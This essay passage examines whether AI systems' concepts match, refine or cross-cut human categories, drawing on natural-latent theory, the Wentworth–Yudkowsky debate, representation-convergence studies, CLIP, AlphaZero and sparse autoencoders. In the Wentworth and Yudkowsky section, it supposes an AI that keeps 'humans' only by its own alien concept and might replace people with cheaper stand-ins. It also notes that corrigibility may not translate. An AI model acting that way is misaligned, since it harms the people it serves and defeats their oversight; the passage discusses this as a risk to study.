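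A guarantee in bits may fail to cover a rare distinction. If a poisonous lookalike makes up one plant in 1,000, the distinction between it and the safe plants accounts for only about 0.011 bits, so an AI could treat them as the same and stay well within a tolerance of 0.12 bits.

The theorem still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy are only approximate, but it can fail when the agents' predictions differ even slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. One agent is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the message. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message and the second agent's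 is empty.

Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads 50 times in a row, and these two agents disagree about nearly every message. A commenter on the post objected that they live in very different worlds, and the post suggests that another measure of closeness might be better. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* instead uses agents that look for the shortest description of their data. According to the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, that version does tolerate small disagreements. But people and an advanced AI may disagree a lot, since we would build the AI partly to predict things that we can't.

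Many of the things people value would also fail the redundancy condition:

- A slow poison that leaves no visible sign isn't readable from any leaf. If neither agent can observe it, agreeing on predictions doesn't force either of them to represent it.
- A friend's happiness shows in some of the friend's behaviour, but a friend who hides their unhappiness may look the same in every recording.
- Whether somebody freely agreed to a medical treatment may depend on one private conversation that left no trace anywhere else.

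By contrast, a person's death leaves traces almost everywhere in their life, so an AI that predicts human affairs would have trouble avoiding the concept of death. A commenter in the *Natural Latents* discussion says that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

The theorem also covers an agent's latent variable as a whole, not each of the pieces a network divides it into. It doesn't guarantee that the function from one latent variable to the other is short or easy to find. In the same discussion, one of the researchers warns that anyone applying the theory directly to language models is probably very confused.

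### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth nonetheless expects most human concepts to translate, because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to summarise it in the same ways. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to this hypothesis. Yudkowsky had called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that the contents of GPT-3 would translate well into human thought.

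Wentworth gives about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right, in which case he thinks a 99 per cent probability of doom would be reasonable. An AI couldn't follow instructions faithfully if it had no concepts that matched the words in them. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that version but takes fewer resources.

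Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the passage Wentworth quoted. He expects some agreement about the parts of the world that an AI only has to predict, and wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects more mismatch in concepts about actions, and much more in concepts that depend on the mind using them. An AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't a fact about the environment. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky counts human values among these mind-dependent concepts, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. A commenter on *The Plan* suggests love, humour and probably consciousness as further examples.

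The two men therefore disagree much more about values than about physics. One reply to Yudkowsky is that a system has to represent people's values to predict their behaviour. In the theorem's terms, what someone cares about could be inferred from any large enough sample of their behaviour, much as a gas's temperature can be inferred from any large enough part of it. This seems right for stable preferences that people regularly act on, but less so for what they would come to value if they thought for longer, because their behaviour so far may not reveal it.

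An AI's concepts can be alien to humans without cross-cutting human ones. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model contains every human being, but its reasoning never uses human categories, so people would have to specify their instructions in terms of the fields. This AI's model refines the human one, so human concepts can be translated into it, but the translation is enormously long. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky's position is mainly about the length of such translations, which would require developers to instil them very precisely. If the AI instead merged things that people distinguish, even a very long translation could not be exact.

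A commenter replied that the quantum AI could predict what a person would say when asked whether something counts as, for example, "the company". Another answered that this works only while there is a real person to predict. Otherwise, the AI has to rely on some internal stand-in for the person's judgement, which may have matched that judgement only in the cases that came up in training.

Systems that learn from human writing start with concepts closer to ours than this. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that current AI systems have to grasp concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives but doesn't guarantee it. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful in *Concept Alignment*, arguing that fluent use of a word doesn't prove that a system has the concept behind it, and that people should check whether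 its concepts match ours before trying to align values.

### What a mismatch has to show

Researchers can easily find things that a network separates and people merge, because a network rarely responds to two different inputs with exactly the same internal activity. The evidence for cross-cutting therefore depends on whether the network also merges things that people separate. Both a network's final answers and the tools researchers use to look inside it can merge things that its inner layers separate.

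### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistics of the world. The team compared 78 vision models by checking whether pairs of models agreed about which images are most similar to a given image. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. When language models read captions of the images, the better ones also agreed more with vision models, but the highest agreement score between the two kinds was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

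Later tests have given mixed results. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between the numerical codes that different models assign to texts, without seeing both models' codes for the same text. This would be very hard if the codes shared no structure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many similarity scores rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

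Two systems can agree about which things are similar and still divide them into different categories. Suppose the six plant species are in a row, numbered 1 to 6, and people and the AI both consider neighbouring species the most similar. People divide the row after 2 and 4, while the AI divides it after 1, 3 and 5, so their categories share no boundary. Convergence of this kind makes a translation easier to find where one exists, but it doesn't prevent cross-cutting. These studies also mostly compare networks with one another, so they can't show that networks and people have the same category boundaries.

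### Language models and everyday categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with people using three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. An algorithm sorted the words into as many groups as people had used, based on the embeddings (lists of numbers) that many language models assign to them. The groups matched the human categories much better than chance. The models did worse on finer distinctions. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but such judgements corresponded only weakly to how close a word's embedding was to its category's.

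The design gave the algorithm as many groups as there were human categories, so any mismatch between the two had to be cross-cutting. One partition can refine a different one only if it has more cells. Even an AI that recognized all six plant species could end up with groups that cross-cut the human categories, because forcing its codes into three groups might produce {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}.

The mismatch may therefore come from the method. The study mainly used the codes at a model's input, before the model's layers have processed the word in context, and its sorting algorithm grouped words only by the distance between their codes. Even if this method puts "penguin" in an odd group, the model can still identify a penguin as a bird. The study is better evidence that models organize words differently from people than that they lack any human category.

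In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues instead asked models which of three objects was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers covering 1,854 objects. They summarized the answers with 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. This is again evidence of similar neighbourhoods, here between models and people, but it doesn't show whether the models merge any particular concepts.

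### Shape, texture and snow

Image classifiers provide the clearest case of cross-cutting answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the surface, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was 22.1 per cent. Sorting by shape puts the elephant-skinned cat with the furry cats, while sorting by texture puts it with the elephants.

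A network that classifies images by texture may still represent their shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that they could decode much of the shape from the inner layers of such networks, even though the networks mostly didn't use it in their answers. Networks also used shape more as they grew. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) described a vision model with 22 billion parameters that chose shape over texture 87 per cent of the time.

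Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that labeled an animal a wolf if there was snow behind it. "Wolf" and "snowy background" cross-cut, since there are wolves on grass and huskies on snow. But this is weak evidence about how often networks make this kind of mistake, because the researchers who built the classifier chose its few training photographs to produce it.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, came closer to showing a real merge. They studied CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which many chatbots of the time used to process images. They searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically but that another network, trained on images without captions, encoded very differently. People could easily see the differences, such as which way an animal was facing. They then wrote 300 questions about 150 of these pairs, two for each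 pair, and gave credit for a pair only if both answers were right. People scored 95.7 per cent. The best chatbot they tested, Google's Gemini, scored 40.7 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

The mismatch here probably lies in the model, because captions rarely mention which way an animal faces, so CLIP's training did little to preserve the distinction. CLIP also separates many pictures that people would describe in the same words, so its model roughly cross-cuts the human one. However, the codes are only almost identical, so a better decoder might recover some of the difference. The chatbots also date from early 2024, and newer systems process images much better, so the scores are better evidence of how a merge can arise than of how common such merges are now.

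### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. It is therefore a better test of whether AI and human concepts converge independently than any system trained on human writing. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained simple decoders on its internal activity and recovered many concepts that human players use, some much more accurately than others. AlphaZero apparently learned these concepts on its own.

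In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people lack. They searched for directions in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from examples and it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

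Four leading grandmasters then each tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's own moves in those positions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and positions, practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result fits Kuhn's idea that people can learn a foreign category from examples without first having a word for it.

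The study shows that AlphaZero separates positions that even the best players had treated alike, but not that it merges any that they separate, so its model could still refine theirs. The study also gave grandmasters only concepts that a second network could learn, which excluded the concepts most likely to be impossible to teach.

Chess is also an easy case for refinement because the network receives the complete position, whereas no AI system receives the complete state of a hospital or a garden. The chess network therefore has all the information it needs to recover any human classification of positions, unless its layers discard some of it.

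### Features that depend on the tool

Much recent research on concepts in neural networks uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a larger network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. Researchers choose how long the list is.

A feature for one broad topic in a short list may become several features for narrower topics in a longer one. Researchers call this feature splitting. When the narrow features together cover the broad one, the split is a refinement.

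Features can also have odd gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined features that seemed to represent the first letter of a word. One appeared to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive for "short", because a separate feature for "short" already represented its first letter. Someone who relied on the first feature would miss some of the words it seems to cover. The human category is still there, divided between two features. The gap arises because the autoencoder is trained to use few features at once, and it uses one fewer when the "short" feature represents both the word and its first letter. Changing the number of features in the autoencoder didn't solve the problem.

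In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any one of the feature lists that sparse autoencoders produce is the right one. They moved features from long lists into shorter ones. Some captured information that the short list had missed, so the short list was incomplete. Others replaced features that the short list already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many of those features broke down into others. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

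Those three categories cross-cut one another, since there are obscure German scientists and famous German singers. "Einstein" is a small region where all three overlap, much as "species 2" is where "food" overlaps {2, 3}. An analyst with a longer list might therefore find a cell of a common refinement, while an analyst with a shorter list finds the cross-cutting categories that produced it. Neither list shows whether the network uses the cell or the categories.

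Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Each autoencoder learned about 131,000 features, but they had only about 30 per cent of their features in common. All of the disagreement therefore came from the autoencoders rather than from the language model or the data.

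A feature that fits no human concept, or straddles two, doesn't show that the network's own concepts do the same. A researcher who finds a feature that covers part of "food" and part of "medicine" could train a new autoencoder from another starting point and see whether the feature returns. A more direct test would be to train a decoder to separate the two human categories using the network's full activity. If several strong decoders fail on examples that people find easy, as may be true of some of CLIP's pairs, the network has probably merged something that people separate.
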